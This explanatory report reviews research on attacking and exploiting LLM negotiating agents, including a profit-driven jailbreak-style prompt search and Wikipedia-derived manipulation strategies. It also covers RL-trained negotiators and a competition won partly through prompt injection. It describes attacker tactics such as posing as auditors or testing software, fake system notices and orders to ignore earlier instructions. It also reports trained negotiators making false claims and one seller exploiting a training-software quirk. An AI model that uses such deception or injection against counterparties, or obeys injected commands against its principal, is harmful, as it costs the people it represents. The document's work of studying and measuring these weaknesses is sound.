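Each game has two players, who can exchange messages for up to ten turns. In *ultimatum bargaining*, they divide 100, and each has a private cost of 30 if they reach a deal. A player's surplus is its share minus 30, so the two surpluses from any deal add up to 40. An even split gives each player a surplus of 20. If they don't reach a deal, both get zero, so a player does better to refuse a share below 30.

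The trade game has the same limits as the invented sale, so again there is a surplus of $40 to share.

In the auction, two bidders each value an item at 30. They can talk before each submits one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. In the last game, the players can fund a shared project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. Each secretly commits a contribution. If the total reaches 100, the project goes ahead; otherwise both get their money back.

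### What the search changes

Wang and colleagues adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding prompts that make a model break its safety rules. The original method uses a second language model to judge each attempt, while their version uses the attacker's average profit.

The search keeps four prompts per round and tries three variants of each over five rounds, for at most 60 candidates against each target. The paper doesn't give the number of practice episodes per candidate, but even at ten each, a search would take at most 600 negotiations.

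The search changes GPT-5.2's instructions, and GPT-5.2 writes each message in response to the target's messages, so the winning prompt is a general approach rather than a fixed script. The algorithm discards the old prompts after every round, even if they earned more than their variants. It can therefore lose a good tactic, which is one reason to treat the results as a lower bound on what an attacker could earn.

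### Deals worse than no deal

Before the search, ultimatum bargaining ended close to an even split. The table shows mean surpluses over 20 episodes. The last column is the sum of the two sides' surpluses after the search.

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search | Sum after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 40.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 40.00 |
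| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 40.00 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 40.00 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 26.00 |

GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 out of 100 in every episode, losing 25 each time, although it could have refused and lost nothing.

Because of these losses, we can measure exploitability without choosing a particular equilibrium as the benchmark. Many splits can be equilibria, but no player in an equilibrium accepts less than it would get by refusing, so the attacker can earn at most 40 in any of them. The attacker earned 65 against GPT-OSS-120B, so that agent's exploitability is at least 25 whichever equilibrium is used.

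GPT-5.2's milder-looking average combines two very different outcomes, completed deals and failed ones. The two surpluses sum to 40 when a deal closes and to zero when it fails. The average sum is 40 for the other five targets, so all their deals closed. For GPT-5.2 it is 26, or 65% of 40, so the model apparently accepted 13 of the 20 deals and refused the other 7.

Dividing by 0.65 gives averages of 60.15 for the attacker and −20.15 for GPT-5.2 across the 13 accepted deals. In those deals, GPT-5.2 took about 10 of the 100 and left the attacker about 90. GPT-5.2 lost much more than Kimi-K2, even though the attacker earned less from it on average. Kimi-K2 closed every deal, typically at a share just below its cost of 30.

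The attacker earned 20.25 from GPT-5.2 before the search and 60.15 per deal after it, so the search improves its earnings as long as GPT-5.2 accepts more than about a third of the time.

### A mislabelled interval

Wang and colleagues present their 95% confidence intervals as being for the attacker's gain, but the numbers fit the attacker's surplus after the search. For GPT-5.2, the interval from 25.28 to 52.92 is centered on the surplus after the search, 39.10, and excludes the gain of 18.85. The same is true of the other five targets.

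The width of GPT-5.2's interval also supports the estimate of seven refusals. Thirteen results of 60.15 and seven of zero have a standard deviation of about 29.4, which gives a 95% interval of 13.8 either side of the mean, close to the published 13.82. If the baseline varied little, the interval for the gain should be roughly 5 to 33. The search very probably helped against GPT-5.2, but 20 episodes are too few to measure the gain precisely.

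### The other three games

The attacker's mean surplus rose in all 24 combinations of game and target. These are the results outside ultimatum bargaining, before and after the search:

| Target | Auction | Trade | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
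| GLM-4.6 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

The attacker in the trade game appears to be the buyer, since all the published sample messages come from someone trying to rent computing hardware. If so, a surplus of 60.3 means that GPT-OSS-120B accepted just under $20 for something that cost it $40.

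GPT-5.2 did better as a seller than in ultimatum bargaining. None of the 20 talks can have failed, because a single zero would have made the interval much wider. Its average price was therefore $43.25, down from about $62 before the search. It still covered its cost on average, but its surplus fell from about $22 to $3.25.

In the shared project, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 every time for something worth 70 to it. In the auction, the target instead loses out by bidding too low, which never costs it money but lets the attacker win the item for almost nothing. The attacker averaged 29.2 out of a possible 30 against GPT-OSS-120B.

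### What the winning attackers wrote

Wang and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages by similarity and had a language model label the groups. Some groups contain ordinary bargaining, such as a low opening offer, small reciprocal concessions, a proposal to split evenly or a question about the seller's lowest price. Others contain false claims about deadlines, budgets or how the game calculates payoffs. In another type, the attacker poses as an auditor, an administrator or the testing software and tells the target to accept.

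The paper concludes that the attackers did not rely mainly on *prompt injection*, which means hiding commands to a model in material it is supposed to treat only as information. That is hard to judge from the appendix, where about half of the 21 groups of tactics involve fake authority, fake system notices or orders to ignore earlier instructions. The number of groups doesn't show how often each tactic was used, so ordinary negotiation may still have been more common. But the published figures don't show how much of the profit came from honest bargaining.

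That split affects how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Claiming to be the testing software may work better on an agent that is being tested than on one making a real purchase. A filter that removes commands from the other side's messages could also block some of these tactics, but not anchors or slow concessions. The search rewarded only profit, so it did not favor tactics that would survive such a filter or that a seller could lawfully use.

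### Rules written from the worst episodes

The researchers then used the attacks to improve the targets. They collected the episodes in which a target had lost money or, for auctions, in which the attacker's surplus was at least 25. They gave these episodes to the target model, which wrote a short list of notes on its recurring mistakes. Without changing the model's weights, the researchers put the notes before the target's original instructions and ran the target against the same attacker again.

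After hardening, all six targets went from an average loss to an average gain in ultimatum bargaining. GPT-5.2 improved from −13.10 to 9.30 and GPT-OSS-120B from −25.00 to 7.00. MiniMax-M2.5 ended with the smallest surplus, 1.55. Average surplus also became positive in the trade and shared-project games, and the attacker's surplus no longer reached 25 in any auction episode.

The hardened agents still did much worse than they had before anyone searched for tactics against them. An even split would have given them a surplus of 20, but Qwen3-32B averaged 5.00 after hardening. The published interval for its improvement has no width, although its results before hardening varied, so the interval seems to reflect only the variation after hardening, which was zero. If so, Qwen3-32B took 35 out of 100 every time and the attacker kept 65, for a surplus of 35. That is less than the 64.45 the attacker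 earned before hardening, but well above the 21 it earned before the search.

The other hardened targets' results also vary too little to be a mixture of even splits and refusals. If they closed nearly all their deals, the attacker still earned between about 31 and 38 from each. The agents seem to have learned from the notes not to accept less than their cost, without becoming good at bargaining for more.

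The main test also used an attacker that had prepared for the unhardened agent. This can be misleading, as in the Go experiments, where retrained attackers won again after earlier ones had stopped working. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence, without figures, that most hardened agents held up when the search was repeated against them, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and hardening.

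Researchers can also change the model itself. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that taught small models to open aggressively and concede more slowly in price negotiations. The skill carried over poorly to scheduling. A model trained on marketplace deals arranged meetings in 92% of calendar negotiations, but in 63% of them the time had no value to its user.

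### Thirty thousand strategies from Wikipedia

Two months after *Profit is the Red Team*, a Microsoft team reported far lower failure rates for strong models. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) looked for tactics that human testers would be unlikely to think of. They had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects ranging from game theory to Soviet history, into about twelve negotiating strategies, for a total of roughly 30,000.

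Many of the strategies rest on absurd claims. The buyer may cite an invented treaty that caps prices, announce an emergency that will soon make the goods worthless, or claim that its payment software has a mathematical limit. The researchers suspect that these claims work because training prepares models for manipulation that works on people, not for claims that a human seller would dismiss. A model trained to be helpful may then accept them.

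The researchers tested the strategies in a small coffee market. The seller had ten beans and valued each at $4. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. The buyer and seller had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. GPT-5 (GPT-5.1, according to a note in the post) played the buyer, following one of the strategies. The researchers counted a seller as vulnerable if it sold at a loss, for less than $4 a bean.

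Huang and colleagues found losses in 0.2% of negotiations with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the seller, 0.5% with GPT-5.1, and 17.1% with the small model Qwen3-4B. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5.1 without special strategies, neither side took a loss.

That comparison supports the claim that the strategies caused GPT-5.1's losses. If it ordinarily sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 negotiations would be less than 1%. The post gives no comparable baseline for the other two sellers. Qwen3-4B may have sold at a loss fairly often without any manipulation, as several weak models did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Liang and Xu.

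### Averages over a library

The 0.5% for GPT-5.1 is an average over strategies that nobody had selected for use against it. A counterparty with a rented copy would test the library and keep only the strategies that worked, so the average is weak evidence of what the counterparty could achieve.

An average loss rate of 0.5% could mean that 150 of the 30,000 strategies always make the seller take a loss and the others never do, or that every strategy works once in 200 attempts. In the first case, a counterparty that finds one of the 150 can cause a loss in every later negotiation, whereas in the second it gains nothing by choosing among the strategies.

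Rerunning the successful strategies would distinguish the two cases. If the researchers ran each strategy once, about 150 would produce a loss in either case. Running those 150 another 20 times each would produce 3,000 losses in the first case and about 15 in the second. Microsoft's published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth. Wang and colleagues' search does select prompts for each target, since each round keeps only the most profitable new prompts and builds the next round's variants from them.

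### Losses and lost profit

Microsoft's measure also leaves out most of what a negotiator can give away. A coffee seller that accepts $4.10 a bean gives up nearly everything it could have gained but doesn't take a loss. In the invented sale, the anchored script costs the buyer $8.50 per negotiation on average but never pushes the price above the buyer's limit, so a count of losses would show no damage.

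This explains much of the difference between the two studies in their most similar games. When GPT-5.2 was the seller in Wang and colleagues' trade game, the attacker's search cut its surplus from about $22 to $3.25. The model still covered its cost on average, so Microsoft's measure would have shown far less damage. Both results fit a strong model that rarely sells below cost but gives up much of its potential surplus.

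Ultimatum bargaining is an exception to that pattern. GPT-5.2 apparently took a loss in 13 of 20 episodes (65%), compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.1 in the coffee market. Selecting the attacker's instructions for the target probably explains a large part of this gap, but the experiments also used different models and different games. A coffee seller only has to compare the price with $4, while the target in ultimatum bargaining has to subtract its cost from its share, and some attackers made false claims about that calculation. Running both methods on the same model in the same game would show how much each difference matters, but no one has done this.

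The studies also disagree about which tactics work. Huang and colleagues found that models held firm against anchors, strategic concessions and appeals to authority but gave way to stranger tactics, while Wang and colleagues' search repeatedly settled on anchors and false authority. The different measures may partly explain this too, because an anchor that moves the price from $6 to $4.50 a bean doesn't count as a success for the buyer in the coffee market. Huang and colleagues' explanation that strange tactics work because they fall outside a model's training is plausible, but their loss rates don't test it. A direct test would compare the profit from ordinary and strange tactics.

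### Microsoft's follow-up

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can resist such strategies, a follow-up promised five days earlier in the report on the coffee experiment. It covers GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model represents a user who wants to buy a product or arrange a meeting, and the other side always runs Gemini 3 Flash.

The benchmark measures the share of the available value that the agent secures. A buyer scores 1 if it pays the seller's limit price and 0 if it pays its own limit. If the seller's limit is $40 and the buyer's is $80, a price of $60 would score 0.5.

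All four models scored at or near zero as buyers, even against sellers who did not try to manipulate them. They almost always reached a deal, but often at the worst price in the bargaining range. The seller opened every negotiation with a price above the buyer's limit, so anchoring may have contributed.

Microsoft Research also compared each of the agents' bargaining actions with the one prescribed by a simple rule for a competent representative. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly and got a poor price in 95% of the purchases. The other three got poor prices in roughly 90% of theirs despite following a sound process.

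Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome helped only partly. GPT-5.4 improved most, by 0.12 in purchases and 0.21 in calendar negotiations, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. In the invented sale, where the two limits are $40 apart, a gain of 0.12 would save the buyer $4.80.

The researchers then introduced manipulative counterparties. Microsoft's benchmark documentation, *Generating data*, describes two kinds of attack, scripts written by people and strange strategies generated from Wikipedia. Both are meant to extract private information, worsen the outcome or make the agent skip its checks. In calendar negotiations, attacks substantially lowered the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they engaged with the attacker. Models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to engage.

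In purchases, the models refused more often, and those that went ahead scored about as badly as they had against ordinary sellers. This doesn't show that the models resisted the attacks, because the scores were already near zero and a buyer that pays more than its limit also scores zero. An attack that pushes a buyer from $80 to $95 therefore wouldn't change the score.

### Tests of newer models

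More recent negotiation benchmarks include newer models but don't search for the best tactics against each one. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) runs 13 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through the same 1,800 negotiations against simulated opponents with six kinds of behaviour. This makes the comparison fair, but opponents fixed in advance can't search for a particular model's weakness. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (July 2026) adds flattery and injected commands to the counterparty's messages, but its counterparty also follows fixed rules.

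GPT-5.2 seems to be the newest model anyone has publicly tested with a profit-driven search. Later models may be harder to exploit, but a model's good score against a fixed opponent isn't evidence of that, because the search raised the attacker's profit against every target Wang and colleagues tried.

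## Negotiators trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent

The search in *Profit is the Red Team* rewrote the attacker's instructions but left the attacking model, GPT-5.2, unchanged. A counterparty can also train its own model, using profit in practice negotiations as the reward. This method, *reinforcement learning*, adjusts the model's weights after each batch of negotiations to make the more profitable choices more likely.

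The counterparty needs the weights of its own model, but it can rent the opponent. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights OpenAI doesn't publish. A run of 64 training steps took 8,192 negotiations. When they later tested two frontier models against each other, the fees came to about 7 cents per negotiation. At that price, a run's negotiations would cost about $565, plus the computing for the training.

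The owner of a negotiator trained by reinforcement learning has to read transcripts to find out which tactics it uses, because what the model has learned is spread across billions of weights. A search over instructions instead produces a prompt that the owner can read.

### Why a frozen opponent leads towards a best response

Suppose a buyer with strategy *π* trains against a seller with strategy *σ*. Training tries to raise the buyer's average reward,

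*J*(*π*) = E[*R* | *π*, *σ*].

If the seller is frozen and the reward *R* is the buyer's profit, the strategy with the highest *J* is the best response to *σ*. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) kept their opponent fixed partly so that the training target wouldn't change. They add that two models learning together can settle into degenerate habits.

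The studies below all use a method called GRPO, which has the model negotiate over the same item several times and compares the results. Each negotiation gets an *advantage*,

*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If eight negotiations earn an average reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a negotiation that earned 0.7 has an advantage of 1, so training makes the text the model wrote in it more likely. A negotiation that earned 0.3 has an advantage of −1, so training makes its text less likely.

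Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent only approximates a best response. Training stops after a limited number of steps, and it can reinforce only behaviour that the model sometimes tries. Many set-ups also penalise the model for drifting far from its original behaviour, or reward things other than profit.

### A buyer trained against its own starting model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, came close to rehearsal against a rented copy. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who built the opponent simulator.) In April 2026 they reported training a buyer that ran Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion parameters, or weights. The frozen seller ran the same model. For a deal, the buyer's reward is

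*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|,

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *P* the price and *C* the seller's cost. For a price within the bargaining range, this is the same score that *SocialReasoning-Bench* gives a buyer. If the budget is below the cost, any purchase earns a negative reward. The researchers limit *R* to between −1 and 1. Talks that end without a deal earn 0, and a buyer that offers more than its budget or breaks the required format gets −1.

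The simulator also blocks any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to talk the seller into a loss the way the attackers in *Profit is the Red Team* did. It could only learn to take more of the bargaining range.

Each training step used 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products from a set of Amazon listings, so 60 steps used about 31,000 negotiations. The untrained buyer made opening offers close to its budget. Over the first 12 steps it learned to open much lower, and by step 20 it was opening so low that many talks failed. It then raised its opening offers for about ten steps before lowering them again, this time closing about 90% of the possible deals.

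Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion. The longer conversations fit that explanation, but the buyer may just have learned how long to hold out before this seller gives way. Repeating the test without messages, as Liang and Xu did, would help distinguish the two explanations. In one published example, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. It opened at $10 and paid $30 after falsely claiming that it could go no higher, which earned it a reward of 0.79.

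### Testing the buyer against GPT-5.4

The researchers tested the buyer on 128 new products, against the training opponent and against a GPT-5.4 seller it had never met. These are the average rewards:

| Buyer | Against the Qwen3-30B seller | Against the GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | −0.274 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.182 |

GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller than Qwen for every buyer, so the trained buyer's drop from 0.766 against Qwen to 0.408 against GPT-5.4 isn't strong evidence that it had specialised in Qwen. The GPT-5.4 buyer's score also fell, by more than half. Against both sellers, the trained buyer scored about twice as high as the GPT-5.4 buyer.

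The rise from −0.274 to 0.408 overstates how much the buyer's bargaining improved. Against GPT-5.4, the untrained buyer offered more than its budget in 32.4% of negotiations and scored −1 each time. Without those penalties, its average would have been about 0.05. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from learning to stay within budget, which a simple software check could have enforced. The remaining gain is about 0.36, compared with about 0.65 against the training opponent after the same adjustment.

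The trained buyer also closed only 75% of possible deals with a GPT-5.4 seller, compared with 92% against the training opponent. The GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91% with the same seller, so the trained buyer's opening offers may have been too aggressive for that seller.

The published scores may not fully include those failed deals. According to the paper, a failed deal earns a reward of zero, while a separate measure gives the buyer's share of the bargaining range in completed deals only. Against GPT-5.4, both are 0.408, which can't be right if a quarter of the deals failed. The trained buyer scores higher than the GPT-5.4 buyer whether or not 0.408 includes the failures. If it leaves them out, the trained buyer's average is about 0.31 and the GPT-5.4 buyer's is about 0.17.

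So the buyer had learned something that also works on a model from another company. This does not show general bargaining skill, because language models from several companies are susceptible to anchors, and very low opening offers may exploit that shared weakness. The buyer's advantage also depended on the seller's willingness to compromise. When the researchers told the Qwen seller to refuse almost every offer, the trained buyer's score fell to 0.117.

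### A gain against only one family

Tabacof and Joglekar designed their October 2026 study to detect strategies that work only on models related to the training opponents. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. A contract scored between 0 and 1 depending on how good it was for the seller, and failed talks scored −0.3. Even the worst contract therefore scored higher than no contract, so the sellers had no reason to walk away.

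Each seller then negotiated 1,152 times, half against GPT-5.6-Terra and half against Claude Sonnet 5. Neither buyer had appeared in training, but GPT-5.6-Terra is from the same model family as the training opponents.

Averaged over both buyers, training raised the smallest seller's score by 0.001 and the largest one's by 0.078. The researchers then increased the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Tripling it raised the smallest seller's gain to 0.037. At ten times the standard rate the gain was 0.050, which looks better still until the two buyers are separated:

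| Learning rate for the 2.3-billion-parameter seller | Gain against GPT-5.6-Terra | Gain against Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.015 | −0.013 |
| Triple | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| Ten times | 0.112 | −0.012 |

The paper reports the last row directly, and the other gains are approximations based on its averages. At ten times the standard rate, the 95% confidence interval is 0.084 to 0.141 against GPT-5.6-Terra and −0.040 to 0.017 against Claude Sonnet 5. At triple the rate, the seller seems to have gained at least as much against the unrelated buyer.

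The seller trained at the highest rate had mostly learned not to concede. In talks that failed, it repeated the same refusal until the end, and the share of its talks that ended in a deal fell from 94% to 88%. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that it had learned a strategy that worked on the GPT buyers but not on Claude.

It had also learned to exploit a quirk of the training software. When accepting an offer during training, a seller could add terms the buyer had never offered, and the software would put them in the contract. The final tests ignored such additions, but this seller still made them in 56% of the acceptances that closed a deal. Untrained sellers and those trained at the standard rate did so in at most 5%. A strategy fitted to the counterparty's own simulator in this way would be useless in a live deal.

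Training against GPT buyers doesn't always produce a seller that works better on GPT models. The 31-billion-parameter seller, trained at triple the standard rate, gained 0.080 overall and scored almost the same against both buyers. It began nearly every negotiation by proposing specific terms, up from 26% before training. If accepted unchanged, these openings would have been worth an average of 0.757 to the seller, 0.135 more than the final deals. This looks like anchoring, but the researchers can't say whether the openings caused the gain. The 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained more, 0.089, and opened this way in only 21% of negotiations.

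The study supports a warning about averages more strongly than a general claim about model families, because the researchers trained each seller once and tested only one buyer from each family. GPT-5.6-Terra may give in more easily to any stubborn seller, including one that has never trained against a GPT model.

### Training that made a buyer worse against its own opponent

Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They then trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the bargaining range in completed deals:

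| Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% |

The imitation stage is good evidence that gains transfer across model families. After imitating one company's model negotiating with itself, the buyer did much better against two models from another company. It had not yet trained against either, so it can't have been exploiting a weakness it had found in them.

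Reinforcement learning then undid these gains. Bergemann and colleagues argue that it taught the models to close deals at the expense of price. That fits the results for their 14-billion-parameter seller, whose deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49% after imitation and rose to 99% after reinforcement learning. It doesn't fully explain the results for the buyer in the table. After imitation, that buyer closed about 70% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and averaged about 28% of the available surplus, counting failures as zero. After reinforcement learning, it couldn't have averaged more than 20.4% even if it had closed every deal.

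Training against GPT-4.1 had therefore made the buyer earn less from GPT-4.1. The reward may be responsible, because profit contributed at most 1 of its 2.5 points. The rest were for valid formatting, commands that ran without errors and consistent offers. A frozen opponent leads training towards a best response only if the reward depends mostly on profit.

### What training for profit does to honesty

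Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B only to maximise its share of the surplus. In their game, both sides name a price each round, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The researchers trained one side, which knew both limit prices, against an untrained opponent that knew only a range for the trained side's limit. GPT-5.2 then rated the trained side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against its own interest.

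Before training, knowing the other side's limit often gave a negotiator no advantage. In negotiations between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, sellers averaged 47% of the surplus when neither side knew the other's limit, but only 29% when the seller alone knew both limits.

Training made the informed side much more effective. A trained buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the bargaining range, and its honesty rating fell by about 0.35. For sellers, results depended on the training method:

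| Seller's training method | Rise in price, as a share of the bargaining range | Fall in deal rate | Fall in honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35% | 13 points | 0.44 |
| CISPO, a variant | 47% | 28 points | 0.72 |

The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. In the invented sale, a buyer who had set a limit of $80 would pay about $81.

The two sides' combined loss comes from the failed deals. If a seller in the invented sale closed 28 fewer deals per hundred negotiations, the two sides would together lose about $11 per negotiation.

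Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself. The two sides didn't learn to split the surplus evenly. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour, and more talks failed. The main text says this lost up to 14% of the available surplus, but the appendix gives 14% for the trained model selling to an untrained buyer and 8% for the trained model on both sides.

The evidence on honesty is weaker than the evidence on price. The judge could see every offer and both sides' true limits, so it may have treated an extreme demand as a form of dishonesty. In one published comparison, the seller's honesty rating fell from 2 to 0 after training, although its opening message was still a bland remark about fairness. The clear change was in its asking price, which rose from $5.50 to $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. When the researchers trained only the buyer,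 the judge's rating of the untrained seller's honesty also fell slightly.

Still, training for profit alone, like the prompt search, does not penalise false statements, and Liu and colleagues' buyer made one in the cologne sale. A firm that wants an honest negotiator could change the reward to penalise lying.

### An experiment to separate skill from exploitation

To find out what a trained negotiator has learned, researchers would need to test it on the training opponent, on related models and on unrelated ones. None of these studies did all three in its final tests:

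| Study | Training opponent | Another model from the same company | Model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | None | GPT-5.4 |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | None | GPT-5.6-Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Bergemann and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | None |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | None | None |

For each opponent, the researchers would compare the agent with its untrained version on the same items, counting failed deals as zero. A gain against the training opponent alone would suggest a strategy fitted to that model. If the agent gained only against that model and related ones, it would probably be exploiting a weakness those models share. A gain against every language model could still come from a weakness common to all of them, so the test should also include people and rule-based programs that ignore anchors. Only an agent that did better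 against all of these opponents would have shown general bargaining skill.

The experiment should also train a second agent against another family, in case one test opponent is simply easier to push around. Let *g*(GPT, Claude) be the gain of an agent trained against GPT models when it faces a Claude model it hasn't met, and define the other combinations in the same way. The advantage from training against the right family is then

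½ [*g*(GPT, GPT) − *g*(GPT, Claude) + *g*(Claude, Claude) − *g*(Claude, GPT)].

The first two terms, 0.112 and −0.012, come from Tabacof and Joglekar's stubborn seller. If a seller trained against Claude models also gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and lost 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5, the result would be zero, and GPT-5.6-Terra would simply be an easier target for stubborn sellers. If those two figures were swapped, the result would be 0.124, and a buyer would have good reason to worry about counterparties that had trained against any model from the same family as its agent.

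## Whether one model under different instructions behaves the same

A counterparty that rents the right model still can't see the instructions the principal wrote for the real agent. If those instructions change how the agent bargains, a tactic that worked on the copy may fail in the live deal. Three experiments from 2025 each gave many people's instructions to the same model or to a small number of models, and their results seem at first to disagree.

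### A competition on one model

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held an online competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The journal PNAS published the study in 2026 (MIT Sloan, 2026).

In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a consulting contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

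Each agent's system prompt began with the same instruction for the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. The agent's role and the facts of the deal came next, followed by the entrant's own text. Two opponents in the same role therefore differed only in the entrant's text.

Entrants could practise in a sandbox, where they wrote several agents and watched them bargain with each other over a used lamp. Before the final, they had five days with an improved sandbox that added a rental contract. They couldn't see anyone else's instructions, so they were like a counterparty that has the right model but has to guess what the principal told it.

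Practice of this kind is very cheap. From the token counts and prices that Vaccaro and colleagues give, a thousand chair negotiations cost about 89 cents. (Their own figure of 39 cents matches the cost of the models' output alone.)

It doesn't always lead to better instructions, though. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, meaning how firmly the instructions directed the agent to press its own interests. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, instructions became colder and more dominant after the preliminary results came back. In the final's rental contract, warmer agents earned more points on average, and dominance made no detectable difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that many entrants had changed their instructions in an unhelpful way.

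### How the winner found a weakness

Taivo Pungas won the prize for most value claimed with an agent called Inject+Voss. He is chief information officer of Pactum, which sells negotiating software, and he described his search on the company's blog. He has a commercial interest in the post's conclusion, which recommends systems that combine language models with conventional software. The post is still the best available record of someone rehearsing against a shared model and then meeting strangers' agents.

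In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas describes learning everything by trial and error through a single text box. He did not know that his instructions were a small part of a larger prompt, which often overrode them. He tried unsuccessfully to convince other agents that they had already offered him a good price, and to trigger the model's safety training.

Two other approaches worked. One was to ask the other agent, under an innocent pretext, to restate its offers, and it often gave a figure close to its limit. The other was to start with a reasonable price and then propose slightly worse terms each time, adding worthless extras to keep the conversation going until the agent reached the minimum it would accept.

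Pungas's final entry, Inject+Voss, used a prompt injection to get the opposing agent to disclose the offers it might make. Whenever that agent later made a worse offer than those it had disclosed, Inject+Voss replied with a question taken from the negotiation writer Chris Voss, inviting it to reconsider. Pungas noticed that agents tended to stick to what they had revealed.

The tactic could plausibly work under many different instructions because every agent's prompt contained a fallback option it could disclose, whatever personality the entrant had given it. Walsh adds in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a person would probably recognise the request as inappropriate, but developers design language models to follow instructions.

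### How far the tactic carried

The opponents' instructions varied widely. One agent had instructions to thank the other side constantly and offer favours, another to lie and bully to win, and a third to be the worst negotiator possible. At least one had instructions never to reveal its limit.

The results varied too. In the published chair negotiations, the seller could sell the chair to a store for $40 and the buyer could buy a similar one for $120, which left $80 to divide. The average agent claimed $27.64 per negotiation, counting failed talks as zero. Individual agents' averages ranged from $9.80 to $49.13.

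Whichever agent averaged $49.13 must have beaten many of its opponents, not just a few weak ones. No agent closed more than 86% of its chair negotiations. Even if the top agent closed that many, and took the entire $80 every time it got more than half, it would have needed to get more than half in about 37% of its 392 negotiations, which means beating more than 70 of its 196 opponents. This assumes that prices mostly stayed between $40 and $120. Some didn't (in one published transcript, a buyer paid $126 for the chair), but it would take many such prices, or a few extreme ones, to change the conclusion.

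Other agents' ratings put Inject+Voss in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on its opponents. These ratings seem mostly to reflect whether the two sides reached a deal, since their standard deviation was about 0.15 points among completed chair deals and 1.14 across all chair negotiations. Inject+Voss therefore probably had unusually many failed negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues instead interpret its low rating as a consequence of exploitation. Inject+Voss still won on value claimed, even though agents earned nothing from failed price negotiations and only 500 of a possible 3,500 points from failed contract negotiations.

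This is good evidence that a weakness found on one model can survive a change of instructions, but weaker evidence that the weakness belonged to GPT-4o-mini itself. The shared opening included an instruction to forget everything the agent knew about negotiation, which may have removed some caution the model would otherwise have had. Pungas practised on agents with the same opening, so the competition can't show how much of the weakness came from the model and how much from the surrounding text. A company selling a finished negotiating agent might also put fixed text around each customer's instructions, and a counterparty with its own account could then rehearse against both the model and that text.

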